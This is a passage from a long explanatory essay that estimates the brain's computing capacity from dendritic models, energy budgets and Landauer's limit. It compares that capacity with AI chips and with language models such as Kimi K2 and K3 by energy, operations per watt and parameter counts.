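| FLOPs | Point neuron | Neuron with ten subunits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding inputs within the dendrites | 0 | 1,000 |
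| Nonlinear functions in the dendrites | 0 | 100 |
| Adding up at the cell body | 1,000 | 10 |
| Nonlinear function at the cell body | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,010 | 1,120 |

Ten subunits add 11% to the computation. In the extreme case where every input has its own subunit, the 1,000 nonlinear functions in the dendrites take 10,000 FLOPs and the cell body still takes 1,010, so the neuron needs about 11 times as much computation as the point neuron.

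The tree shape is essential here because it limits which inputs reach each subunit. If each of 1,000 subunits could receive all 1,000 inputs, the additions alone would take a million FLOPs. Beniaguev's network is wired this way, with each channel in its first layer receiving input from every synapse on the cell.

Several of Carlsmith's experts expected the computation added by real neurons' branching to be nearer the low end. Stephen Baccus, who worked on the retina network, recalled an estimate that about five subunits would be enough, which in this example would add 5%. Chris Eliasmith pointed to arguments that some active processes in dendrites only compensate for the fading of distant signals, which would make the cell behave more like a point.

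### Where the tree argument weakens

The factor of 11 applies when a model updates every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith's main estimate instead counts an operation only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike a second, about one spike arrives per millisecond across the neuron. The point neuron then needs 11 FLOPs per millisecond, one for the addition and ten for the firing decision. If the neuron has 100 subunits and each must be recalculated every millisecond, they add 1,100 FLOPs per millisecond, which makes the total about 100 times higher.

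A model could avoid most of this computation by updating a subunit only when it receives a spike. On average, one subunit would need updating per millisecond, which adds 11 FLOPs and only doubles the total. NMDA currents make this harder because they fade slowly, over about 70 milliseconds in Beniaguev's model. A subunit with ten inputs receives a spike about every 100 milliseconds, and it would often still be changing when the next one arrived. The saving therefore depends on finding a formula that calculates the subunit's later state directly, without simulating each step in between.

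Signals also travel in both directions through the dendritic tree. A dendritic spike can open channels in neighbouring branches, and spikes from the cell body travel back into the dendrites, so a model may have to calculate some branches more than once. Carlsmith thinks the tree structure would still limit how much the branches can communicate.

The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was the most sceptical of the experts who discussed the argument with Carlsmith. He wasn't persuaded by the observation that small multi-layer networks can model dendrites with little compute. Many dendritic effects, he noted, are stronger when inputs arrive together at nearby places, so a small model that works for scattered inputs might fail for clustered ones. He also didn't think it obvious that even neuroscientists' detailed models capture everything a neuron does. If they don't, the compute needed to imitate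 a detailed model doesn't settle how much is needed to imitate the neuron.

### Much smaller models of the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their network set only an upper limit on the cell's complexity, because a better search might find a smaller network, and they published their data so that others could look for one. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) did so in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, using a model structured more like a neuron. Their ELM neuron has a set of memory variables that fade at different rates, somewhat as voltages and ion concentrations do in a cell. Every millisecond, a small network updates these variables based on their current values and the incoming signals.

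The ELM neuron met the same accuracy standard, an AUC of 0.991, with about 53,000 parameters. A version that added up neighbouring synapses into branches before any further processing needed only 8,104. An even smaller version, with 5,329 parameters, had an AUC above 0.9915, slightly better than the seven-layer network.

The table gives the computation each model needs if every parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate per millisecond, which is roughly how such models work:

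| Model of the layer-5 cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 16 billion cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 9.2 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM (an older network with memory) | 266,000 | 5.3 × 10⁸ | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |

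In three years, the computation needed to imitate this cell fell by a factor of about 1,700. Scaling the smallest model up to the whole cortex still gives slightly more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

Spieler and colleagues also tested the model with parts removed. Accuracy required 10 to 20 memory variables, compared with two in Izhikevich's model, and memories lasting about 25 milliseconds were the most useful. Without the hidden layer that combines branches nonlinearly, the fit was much worse, so a point neuron model leaves something out. But simple addition within each branch worked well, as long as neighbouring synapses on the cell were kept together. The smallest model has 45 branches, far more than the five subunits Baccus recalled but fewer than the 1,278 inputs.

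These results partly support the tree argument, but they also provide the best case for counting neurons. In the smallest model, 2,925 of the parameters are synaptic weights, and the other 2,400 or so mostly combine the branches and update the memories. If the model computes everything at every millisecond, the synaptic weights and the other parameters need similar amounts of arithmetic. If it processes synapses only when spikes arrive, a typical cortical neuron needs about 10,000 additions a second for its synapses and almost 5 million FLOP/s for the rest, so nearly all the computation belongs to the neuron as a whole.

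A count of all 86 billion neurons would still be a poor guide to the brain's computing capacity, because modeling a granule cell doesn't take 45 branches. The extra computation probably depends on the size of the dendritic tree, which also determines how many synapses a neuron has. It also depends on how accurate the model must be. All the models in the table had to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, but Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain, though not all.

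### What a good prediction shows about the cell

Popular accounts of the study made stronger claims. According to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021), many neurons might be more accurately described as deep networks of five to eight layers, which would give the brain much more computing capability than people had thought.

The computation needed to predict a cell's output depends on the model used as well as the cell. Carlsmith guesses very roughly that running the original detailed model for every neuron in the brain would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The seven-layer network needs about a thousandth of that, and the ELM neuron with branches needs about a thousandth of what the seven-layer network does. Yet all three describe the same cell and give nearly the same output.

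Carlsmith also points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do whatever a supercomputer can. Similarly, a neuron that is hard to predict needn't be doing anything useful with its complexity. Beniaguev's inputs were random, so the network learned how the cell responds to signals that carry no meaning. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. The elaborate processes in its dendrites and cell body are thought to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication, which a program doing the same task could use directly.

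Beniaguev and colleagues proposed, as a direct test, teaching a layer-5 neuron a task that takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons can do far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do it. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained a detailed model of a layer-5 cell to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two classes. They used the learning rule for the perceptron, the simplest artificial unit, so their experiment tests whether a realistic cell can do the job of a simple unit, not that of a deep network.

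The ELM neuron performed well on harder tasks. It learned to add pairs of spoken digits and to tell whether a path connects two dots in an image it received one pixel at a time. But the version that added digits had 186,000 parameters, more than three times as many as the version that imitated the cell, and the version that did the path task had about 100,000. The researchers also trained it with a method that probably doesn't work in living tissue. They advise against using these results to draw conclusions about what single cortical neurons can learn.

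Some experts thought that a neuron's limited communication was a sign of simplicity. By a rough calculation, it receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and sends out perhaps ten. Carlsmith found this argument promising but incomplete, because producing a few bits can take a lot of computation. For example, factoring the 800-bit number RSA-240 took about 900 years of processor time, even though its factors are no longer than the number itself.

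A neuron's branches may not store much information, whatever they compute. In Beniaguev's account, learning changes only the first layer of the network, where the synapses are, while the deeper layers are fixed and represent how that type of cell combines its inputs. If so, a computer could keep one copy of the deeper layers for all cells of the same type, and nearly all the memory would go to the synapses. The information a brain stores would still grow with its number of synapses, even if the amount of arithmetic also depended on the dendrites.

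### Bigger cells have more synapses

A neuron's shape also affects its computing capacity through the number of synapses it holds, which is roughly the length of its dendrites multiplied by the number of synapses per micrometre. Doubling the length at the same density doubles the synapse count but leaves the neuron count unchanged. In the cerebellum, a neuron count gives a Purkinje cell and a granule cell equal weight, while a synapse count gives the Purkinje cell about 100,000 times more.

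Synapse counts therefore already include much of what a larger dendritic tree adds. They leave out how the tree combines its inputs, and recent studies of human neurons suggest that larger trees do more of this too. The tissue comes from people who had brain surgery for epilepsy or tumours. In a model from Shapira and colleagues, a human pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for the equivalent rat cell, because the human cell has more and longer branches. A formula that combines the number of independent compartments with the number of synapses gives the human cells about ten times the storage capacity of the rodent ones. This capacity is theoretical, and Shapira and colleagues note that it's uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes.

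Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers from the seven-layer study, used the difficulty of predicting a cell as a way of comparing cells. They described it in a preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, and published the final paper in July 2026. They take a network of fixed size, three layers of 128 channels, train it to predict a detailed model of each cell, and convert its accuracy into a score, the Functional Complexity Index. The formula on their data page, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, simplifies to

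index = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives a score of 0, 0.99 gives 0.5 and 0.9 gives 1, so cells that are harder to predict score higher. The sample was 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition*. The human cells scored significantly higher. Aizenbud and colleagues attribute this mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites, and to the density and steeper response of the NMDA receptors.

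Dendritic area and receptor density largely correlate with the number of synapses, but the steeper response doesn't, so two cells with equal numbers of synapses can differ in complexity. The index is safer for ranking cells than for estimating FLOP/s because it measures difficulty for one type of network, and the ELM neuron showed that this difficulty can be much lower with a different design.

Shape also affects which neurons can connect. *Of mice and men* (2025) built computer reconstructions of layers 2 and 3 of the mouse and human cortex. Human pyramidal cells are packed much less densely than mouse ones, but they formed more complex networks, with more and larger groups of cells that all connect to each other. The number and size of the neurons couldn't explain the difference, and the study attributes it to the shape of the dendrites.

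### Networks of more complicated neurons

*The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a Hebrew University press release about the index, expresses the hope that AI could benefit from units as deep and powerful as biological neurons. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) provide evidence on this in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*. They built networks of ELM neurons in which they could separately change the number of neurons, the complexity of each neuron and the number of connections, and tested these networks on adding spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia articles.

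Increasing any of the three improved the results. When the total number of parameters was fixed, networks of moderately complex neurons did best. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters for the Wikipedia task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory variables each to 1,024 neurons with 25, which doubled both the number of neurons and the number of parameters per neuron. Moderately complex neurons also did best when the researchers fixed the number of FLOPs instead.

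The number of neurons is a poor measure of how capable these networks are, because 512 complex neurons can have as many parameters as several thousand simple ones. The number of parameters is a better measure, but some parameters are inside the neurons and don't correspond to synapses. In tests with a fixed number of neurons, the researchers divided each neuron's parameters between connections and internal complexity. The networks performed best when each neuron had about as many connections as there were neurons in the layer. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), which uses the same kind of network, finds that the benefit of matching connections to the layout of the sensory input depends on how complex the neurons are.

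## Twenty watts: what the brain's energy budget pays for

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. That power has to supply every spike and whatever processing the dendrites do, so the brain's energy use provides a check on estimates of its computing that doesn't depend on any model of a neuron. It limits how many signals can cross synapses each second, and it gives some evidence of whether a brain's energy use grows with its number of neurons or of synapses. It also allows a comparison with chips, which engineers rate by operations per second per watt.

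### Paying for ions

Cells get their energy by breaking down ATP, a small molecule that they make mostly from glucose. Most of the ATP that the brain uses for signalling powers pumps in the cell membrane. When a neuron fires, or a synapse opens channels in the receiving cell, sodium ions flow in and the pumps must push them out again. A pump uses one ATP molecule to remove three sodium ions. Some sodium leaks in even when a neuron is silent, so the cell also uses energy to maintain its resting potential, the steady voltage between spikes.

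David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used measurements of rodent neurons to count the ions that flow at each step of signalling, and converted the counts into ATP. Their *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) made spikes the largest cost. But they had borrowed one number from the giant axon of the squid, where sodium flows in while potassium flows out, and the two currents partly cancel. A squid's spike therefore takes four times the minimum amount of sodium. Later measurements showed that spikes in mammalian pyramidal cells take only 1.24 times the minimum, and Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, corrected the budget:

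| Share of signalling energy in rodent cortex | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents through receptors at synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Resting potential | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling neurotransmitter | about 6% | 9% |

Synapses' share of the signalling energy rose from two fifths to nearly three fifths. These shares leave out housekeeping, such as replacing proteins, which takes at least a quarter of the total. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (Karbowski, 2012) fitted a model to measurements from several species and also found a large share for synapses, usually 50 to 90% of the cortex's energy, though less than half in one region of the human cortex. According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the early budgets also overestimated the energy used by spikes, and may have underestimated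 the energy needed to recycle the sacs that hold neurotransmitter.

However, *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) still attributes 45.7% of the human cortex's energy use to spikes and 27% to synaptic activity in the dendrites.

### How often a neuron can afford to fire

Human neurons are larger than rodent ones, so their spikes use more energy. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the 2001 figures up to a human pyramidal cell with 17,500 synapses and estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About 61% of this goes on the synapses that the spike reaches, 33% on carrying the spike along the axon, 6% on its spread into the dendrites, and 0.25% on the cell body.

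Lennie then worked out how many spikes the cortex can afford:

Total energy use of the cortex: 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP per minute

Share that drives the ion pumps (half): 1.7 × 10²¹

Resting potentials of neurons and glia: 1.3 × 10²¹

Left over for spikes: 3.9 × 10²⁰ per minute, or 6.5 × 10¹⁸ per second

The pumps use 2.2 billion ATP molecules for each spike, so the remainder is enough for the 19 billion neurons to average 0.16 spikes per second each, or one every six seconds. Recordings from active neurons often show rates hundreds of times higher, so most others must be nearly silent. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only one cortical neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment.

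The estimate of 0.16 spikes per second is sensitive to its assumptions because it comes from subtracting one large number from another that is only slightly larger. If the pumps use 40% of the energy instead of half, the rate the energy supply allows falls to 0.02, and if they use 60% it rises to 0.30. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once so that spikes used less energy, he got 0.94. The energy supply rules out high averages much more firmly than it determines the true one. On his best estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would make the cortex alone use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

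The 2020 study that favours spikes arrives at 9.6 spikes per second, 60 times Lennie's figure. Its rate is higher because it estimates that each spike uses 363 million ATP molecules, less than a sixth of his estimate, and leaves 3.7 watts for spikes. Lennie leaves about 0.4 watts because he assigns far more of the supply to resting potentials and housekeeping. Karbowski's model gives averages of about one spike per second across species and never more than 2.3, which is much closer to Lennie's figure.

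The same calculation gives a limit on the number of signals that cross synapses, the event Carlsmith counted. With Lennie's count of 17,500 synapses on each of 19 billion neurons, 0.16 spikes per second makes about 5 × 10¹³ events per second in the cortex. Electron microscopy now suggests 9,300 synapses per neuron, a little over half Lennie's count. Each spike would then use less energy, so the energy budget would allow about 0.2 spikes per second, and the number of events would fall only to about 4 × 10¹³ per second. Energy limits the product of synapses and firing rate more tightly than it limits either one, so a cortex with more synapses per neuron would have to fire less often. Lennie's full range of rates gives 7 × 10¹² to 3 × 10¹⁴ events per second, which covers the lower part of Carlsmith's range and extends a little below it.

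The brain's energy use can also give an estimate of its operations per second without a synapse count. In 1989 Ralph Merkle started from the energy a spike needs to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He divided 10 watts by this to get 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second, which he took to be roughly the number of synaptic operations per second. The method works only if signals travel about one jump per synapse, which may not be true.

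### Energy by neuron and by synapse

The cerebellum has four times as many neurons as the cortex but uses about a quarter as much glucose, which suggests that the brain's energy use does not come mainly from cell bodies. The cortex has about 20 times as many synapses as the cerebellum. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011), the average neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as the average neuron in the cerebellum. Multiplying these averages by the human neuron counts gives 240 micromoles of glucose a minute for the cortex and 60 for the cerebellum.

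The cortex therefore uses about four times as much energy as the cerebellum. Synapse counts are a poor guide to this ratio because they would put it at 20, which is too high by a factor of five. Neuron counts are worse because they would put it at a quarter, which is too low by a factor of 17.

The cerebellum's granule cells explain much of the discrepancy. Each has only four or five inputs, but it has a long, thin axon (about 4.5 millimetres in a rat) whose voltage it must constantly maintain. Howarth and colleagues estimate that maintaining resting potentials uses 71% of a granule cell's signalling energy and 54% of the signalling energy in the whole cerebellar cortex, compared with 20% in the cerebral cortex. A rat's Purkinje cell has thousands of times as many active inputs as a granule cell but uses only about 60 times as much energy. Granule cells are so numerous that they use 67% of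 the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy, compared with 15% for Purkinje cells.

Even the energy a neuron uses to hold its voltage goes almost entirely to its fibres, because that energy grows with membrane area and the fibres have nearly all of the membrane. Lennie estimated the effect of halving the density of neurons in the cortex while keeping the synapses and fibres the same. The firing rate the energy budget could support rose only from 0.16 to 0.23 spikes per second, and the cortex's total number of spikes fell.

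Comparisons across species favor counting neurons. Herculano-Houzel found that the energy used per neuron varies by only 40% across mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and people, although their brains differ more than a thousandfold in neuron number. The whole-brain average can therefore reliably predict a mammal's brain energy use from its neuron count, but only if the animal divides its neurons between cortex and cerebellum in roughly the proportions these six do. Elephants divide theirs differently. The average predicts that an elephant's 257 billion neurons use about 1,500 micromoles of glucose a minute, three times the human figure, while separate figures for cortex and cerebellum predict about 300.

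Karbowski tracked the energy used per synapse as animals grow up. Young brains form far more synapses than they keep, so if synapses determine energy use, it should rise and fall with their number. It mostly does, and a synapse in the primate cortex accounts for about 7,000 glucose molecules per second at every age. The energy per synapse does vary in some regions, though. In the cat's visual cortex, synapse density changed 18-fold while energy use changed only fourfold, and in two regions of the human cortex the energy per synapse rose to two or three times its normal level during childhood.

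### Sending signals and combining them

Attwell and Laughlin divided the energy by cell process, while William Levy and Victoria Calvert, of the University of Virginia, separated the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs from the energy it uses to communicate the result elsewhere. Levy and Calvert counted spikes and neurotransmitter release as communication.

The usual figure of 20 watts refers to the glucose available to the brain, and cells lose much of that energy as heat when they make ATP. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) summarises an audit by Levy and Calvert, which starts from 17 watts and assigns about 3.1 watts of ATP to the grey matter of the cortex and 1.85 to the white matter beneath it. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they put computation in the cortex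 at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

The ratio depends heavily on how the energy is counted. A year earlier, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) gave 0.2 watts and a ratio of just over 20. The 0.1 watts is also hard to reconcile with the corrected rodent budget. If currents through receptors took 50% of signalling energy and housekeeping took a quarter of the total, those currents would use more than 1 watt of the grey matter's 3.1. Howarth and colleagues assumed four spikes per second, which explains some of the gap, because a lower rate means fewer currents. Counting all those currents as computation gives a much smaller ratio than 35.

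Levy and Calvert used the audit to explain why neurons have so many inputs. A spike takes a lot of energy however little information it carries, so a neuron that fired after a few inputs would waste most of its energy. Waiting for more inputs makes each spike more informative, but each additional input adds less information than the one before and takes energy too. The neuron therefore gets the most bits per joule at an intermediate number of inputs. Their two predictions of the number of synaptic transmissions needed to fire a neuron were 2,500 and 2,000.

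These numbers fit the anatomy reasonably well. A cortical neuron has about 10,000 synapses. If its inputs fire as often as it does, and a quarter of arriving spikes release neurotransmitter, it receives 2,500 transmissions for each spike it sends. The agreement depends on the assumed release rate, but it suggests that synapses are numerous because spikes use a lot of energy. The number of synapses per neuron would then be a result of the energy budget as well as one of the main demands on it.

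Moving data is also the main use of energy in chips. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. The paper proposes giving artificial networks units with active dendrites, so that each unit computes more for every signal it sends.

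### Operations per watt

Comparing the brain's efficiency with a chip's takes one more calculation. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second by the number of synapses and divides by the brain's power:

0.7 spikes per second × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses = 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second

7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt

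Direct counts suggest a total of 190 trillion synapses, which gives a result of 6.7 trillion. Olin-Ammentorp compared the range with a survey of 170 AI accelerators and found that most were below 3.5 trillion, though some that used 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. He expects the gap to keep shrinking and thinks it could close within a decade.

A chip's rating counts two operations for each connection and the brain figure counts one, so comparing them fairly means halving the chip's rating. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia rates the H100's successor, the B200, at 1,000 watts and about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. Data centres were installing the B200 in large numbers in 2025.

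| | Trillion connections processed per second per watt |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 0.7 |
| B200, 4-bit numbers | 4.5 |
| Brain, 100 trillion synapses | 3.5 |
| Brain, 190 trillion synapses | 6.7 |
| Brain, 1,000 trillion synapses | 35 |

At their rated speeds, the newer chips are about as efficient as a brain that does one simple operation per signal. The number of operations counted per signal affects the comparison far more than the choice of chip. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that the brain performs at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on about 15 watts, which counts many operations per signal. That is 6,700 trillion FLOP/s per watt, more than 700 times the B200's rating. The paper also warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

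Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, observes that you can get any answer for the energy a computer would need to match the brain by choosing how many operations to assume. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power consumption at the time. Sandberg worked backwards and found that this implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most published estimates for the brain. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the computer would need as much power as one H100.

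### Joules per word

Energy per word compares systems by what they produce, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much computing a synaptic event does. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with published measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia chips, assuming two tokens per word, and found that the models used clearly less energy per word than people.

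Kimi K2 needs 65 billion FLOPs per token. An H100 running at peak speed would use roughly 0.05 joules per token, or 0.1 joules per word. Real systems use more.

The low figures depend on large batches, which a chip also needs to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as m + k/b, where m is the extra energy for each request, k is the energy needed to load the model's weights and b is the number of requests in the batch. With 100 requests, each one accounts for a hundredth of the loading energy, but responses arrive more slowly. A brain uses no energy to load its weights, because they are stored in the synapses where it uses them, so it can be efficient while thinking one thought at a time.

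The comparison also treats all 20 watts as the price of talking, although a speaker is seeing, hearing, standing up and keeping their cells alive too. Olin-Ammentorp counts everything because a person can't switch those functions off. In the other direction, a model that writes thousands of hidden tokens to work through a problem before answering uses far more energy per word of its answer than these figures suggest. Learning is a separate cost, and there people do better. A whole human body uses about 100 watts, so 25 years of life take about 22 megawatt-hours, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with training a model of 10 billion parameters, a hundredth the size of Kimi K2. (Copies of a trained model can share that cost.)

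### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell might hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Afterwards, nothing in the cell reveals which value it held. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow that uncertainty to vanish, so it must reappear as disorder in the surroundings, in the form of heat. The minimum heat is

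E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The most bits that a 20-watt machine could erase each second is therefore

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

Sandberg's published figure is 1.6 × 10²², more than twice as high, because he takes the minimum to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is probably a mistake, since the formula gives that value if you use the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural one.

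Spread over 190 trillion synapses, the corrected limit allows 35 million bit erasures per synapse per second. That is far more than simple models of a synapse need, but it constrains the largest estimates. Running the seven-layer network that imitates a pyramidal cell for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and the limit allows only about three erasures for each of those FLOPs. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only the result erases about eight bits, so neurons can't be doing that much ordinary digital arithmetic to produce the same output.

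Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle avoid it. The limit is also lower for a colder machine, though cooling takes energy. Neither exception helps the brain much, because it is warm and noisy.

### Is the brain close to its physical limits?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, argues that the brain's efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the best that physics allows for a conventional machine of its size. If so, engineers who match it will have little room left for improvement. His argument relies on synapses and neurons doing different jobs. A synapse stores a weight and uses it in the same place, so the weight never has to move. Neurons turn the summed result into spikes, much as an analogue-to-digital converter does, and send it over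 longer distances.

Cannell argues that chips are inefficient because they move weights around, and estimates that moving one bit along one nanometre of wire takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Reading 10¹⁵ bits of weights from memory three centimetres away would take 3,000 joules, and doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain sends only neurons' outputs over such distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights. Chips reduce the energy used to move weights by working in large batches.

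Cannell then compares the brain's energy use with his physical minimums. Lennie's figure of 4,000 metres of axon per cubic millimetre gives the cortex about 1.9 billion metres of wiring. Carrying 10 bits per second at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, this wiring would need about 2 watts, not far below the 3.5 watts that Levy and Calvert assign to communication.

For synapses, he assumes that an analogue multiplication with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charged particles, because fewer would leave too much random noise. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, each operation would use 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second would use 0.16 to 1.6 watts.

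Both minimums depend on assumptions that put them well above Landauer's. His principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, not for moving one. The energy to send a signal down a wire depends mainly on the wire's electrical properties and the voltage, so the figure per nanometre reflects the wires that people and evolution have built, not a law of physics. The synapse estimate is very sensitive to precision, because each extra bit takes about four times as many particles. At the often-cited 4.7 bits per synapse, the minimum falls about a hundredfold. Cannell replies that synapses vary and that the most precise ones account for most of the total.

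Other estimates of how far the brain is from the limit disagree by a factor of billions, mainly because they count different things as its computing:

| What counts as the brain's computing | Energy use compared with the physical minimum |
|---|---|
| Precise analogue operations and wiring (Cannell) | about 10 times |
| One bit for each signal at a synapse, at 0.7 spikes per second | about 50 million times |
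| The information a cortical neuron computes (Levy and Calvert) | about 100 million times |
| One bit for each spike (Sandberg) | about 70 billion times |

Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of the energy use to communication and predicted that one aspect of computation happens near the physical limit. Levy's later estimate with Calvert, 100 million times that limit, covers more of what the neuron does when it computes.

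Critics of Cannell also argue that a FLOP is more useful than a synaptic event. A chip can multiply any two numbers in its range, in any order, for any program, whereas a synapse applies one noisy function to one input, and its place in the wiring largely determines how the result is used. Even if a brain and a chip did the same number of operations per joule, the chip's operations could be used for many more kinds of work. Cannell replies that chips running neural networks waste much of this flexibility because they often multiply by zero or wait for memory, yet people still count all of their FLOPs.

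The critics also doubt that all the brain's activity is useful. Engineers can often remove many of a trained network's weights with little loss of ability, and a brain may have similar redundancy. If so, a brain could be close to the most efficient machine possible for doing what its synapses do and still be far from the most efficient machine for thinking. Sandberg gives the example of adding a thousand numbers, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's neurons may handle each signal very efficiently, but they need an enormous number of signals to do a small amount of arithmetic.

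## A trained language model beside a brain: parameters, synapses and copies

Moonshot AI publishes the exact number of parameters in its models, so they can be compared with a brain by number of connections. Kimi K2.6 has one trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time, according to NVIDIA. If one parameter counts as one synapse, K2.6 is 100 to 1,000 times smaller than a brain on the usual estimates of synapse numbers, and 190 times smaller on the direct counts.

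Larger models narrow the gap. Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the largest Chinese models before it, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each have 1.6 trillion. A brain still has 68 times as many synapses as K3 has parameters.

The claim that a parameter equals a synapse could mean that the two store the same amount of information, represent the same number of connections, or contribute equally to what a system can do. The evidence is different for each meaning.

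### How much each one stores

The model and the brain match best in storage. K3's weights take 4 bits each, close to the often-cited 4.7 bits per synapse. The weights fill 1.4 terabytes, while 190 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would fill 112 terabytes, 80 times as much. At the lowest published estimate, a quarter of a bit per synapse, the brain would store only about 6 terabytes, four times as much as K3.

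Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, explain why synapses are the place to look for stored information. They separate a memory system's storage state, the pattern and strength of its synapses, from its activity state, the pattern of firing in its neurons. A hundred neurons that either fire or stay silent can show about 10³⁰ patterns, but only one at a time. A language model has the same division. Its weights stay fixed while it answers a question, and the changing outputs of its units hold the information it is currently processing.

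A brain can also store information in its wiring, because each neuron connects to only some of the others. The wiring of a fully connected layer in an artificial network holds no information, since every input reaches every unit. If a cortical neuron could take its 9,300 synapses from any of a million possible partners, the choice of partners would hold about 8 bits per synapse, more than the synapses' strengths do. The brain's total would then be about 300 terabytes. But much of the wiring probably follows general rules of growth, so only part of this information would have been learned.

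### Several synapses for one connection

In an artificial network, one weight usually describes the whole effect of one unit on another. But two neurons often share several synapses, so the brain has fewer connected pairs of neurons than synapses. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* reports 1 to 8 synapses per connected pair in the mammalian cortex, with an average of 4.3 for excitatory connections. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* assumes an average of 3.36 for a block of 2,000 neurons with 960,000 connected pairs, which gives 3.2 million synapses.

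The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers mapped in 2024 suggests a lower ratio of synapses to connections. About 96.5% of the connections had a single synapse and 3% had two, an average of about 1.04. But the researchers' software had broken many axons into pieces, which can make one strong connection look like several weak ones. When they traced one neuron's axon by hand, 72% of its 397 partners received one synapse, 16% received two, 7% three and 2% four. One nearby inhibitory neuron received 53. The average for this axon was at least 1.5 synapses per partner.

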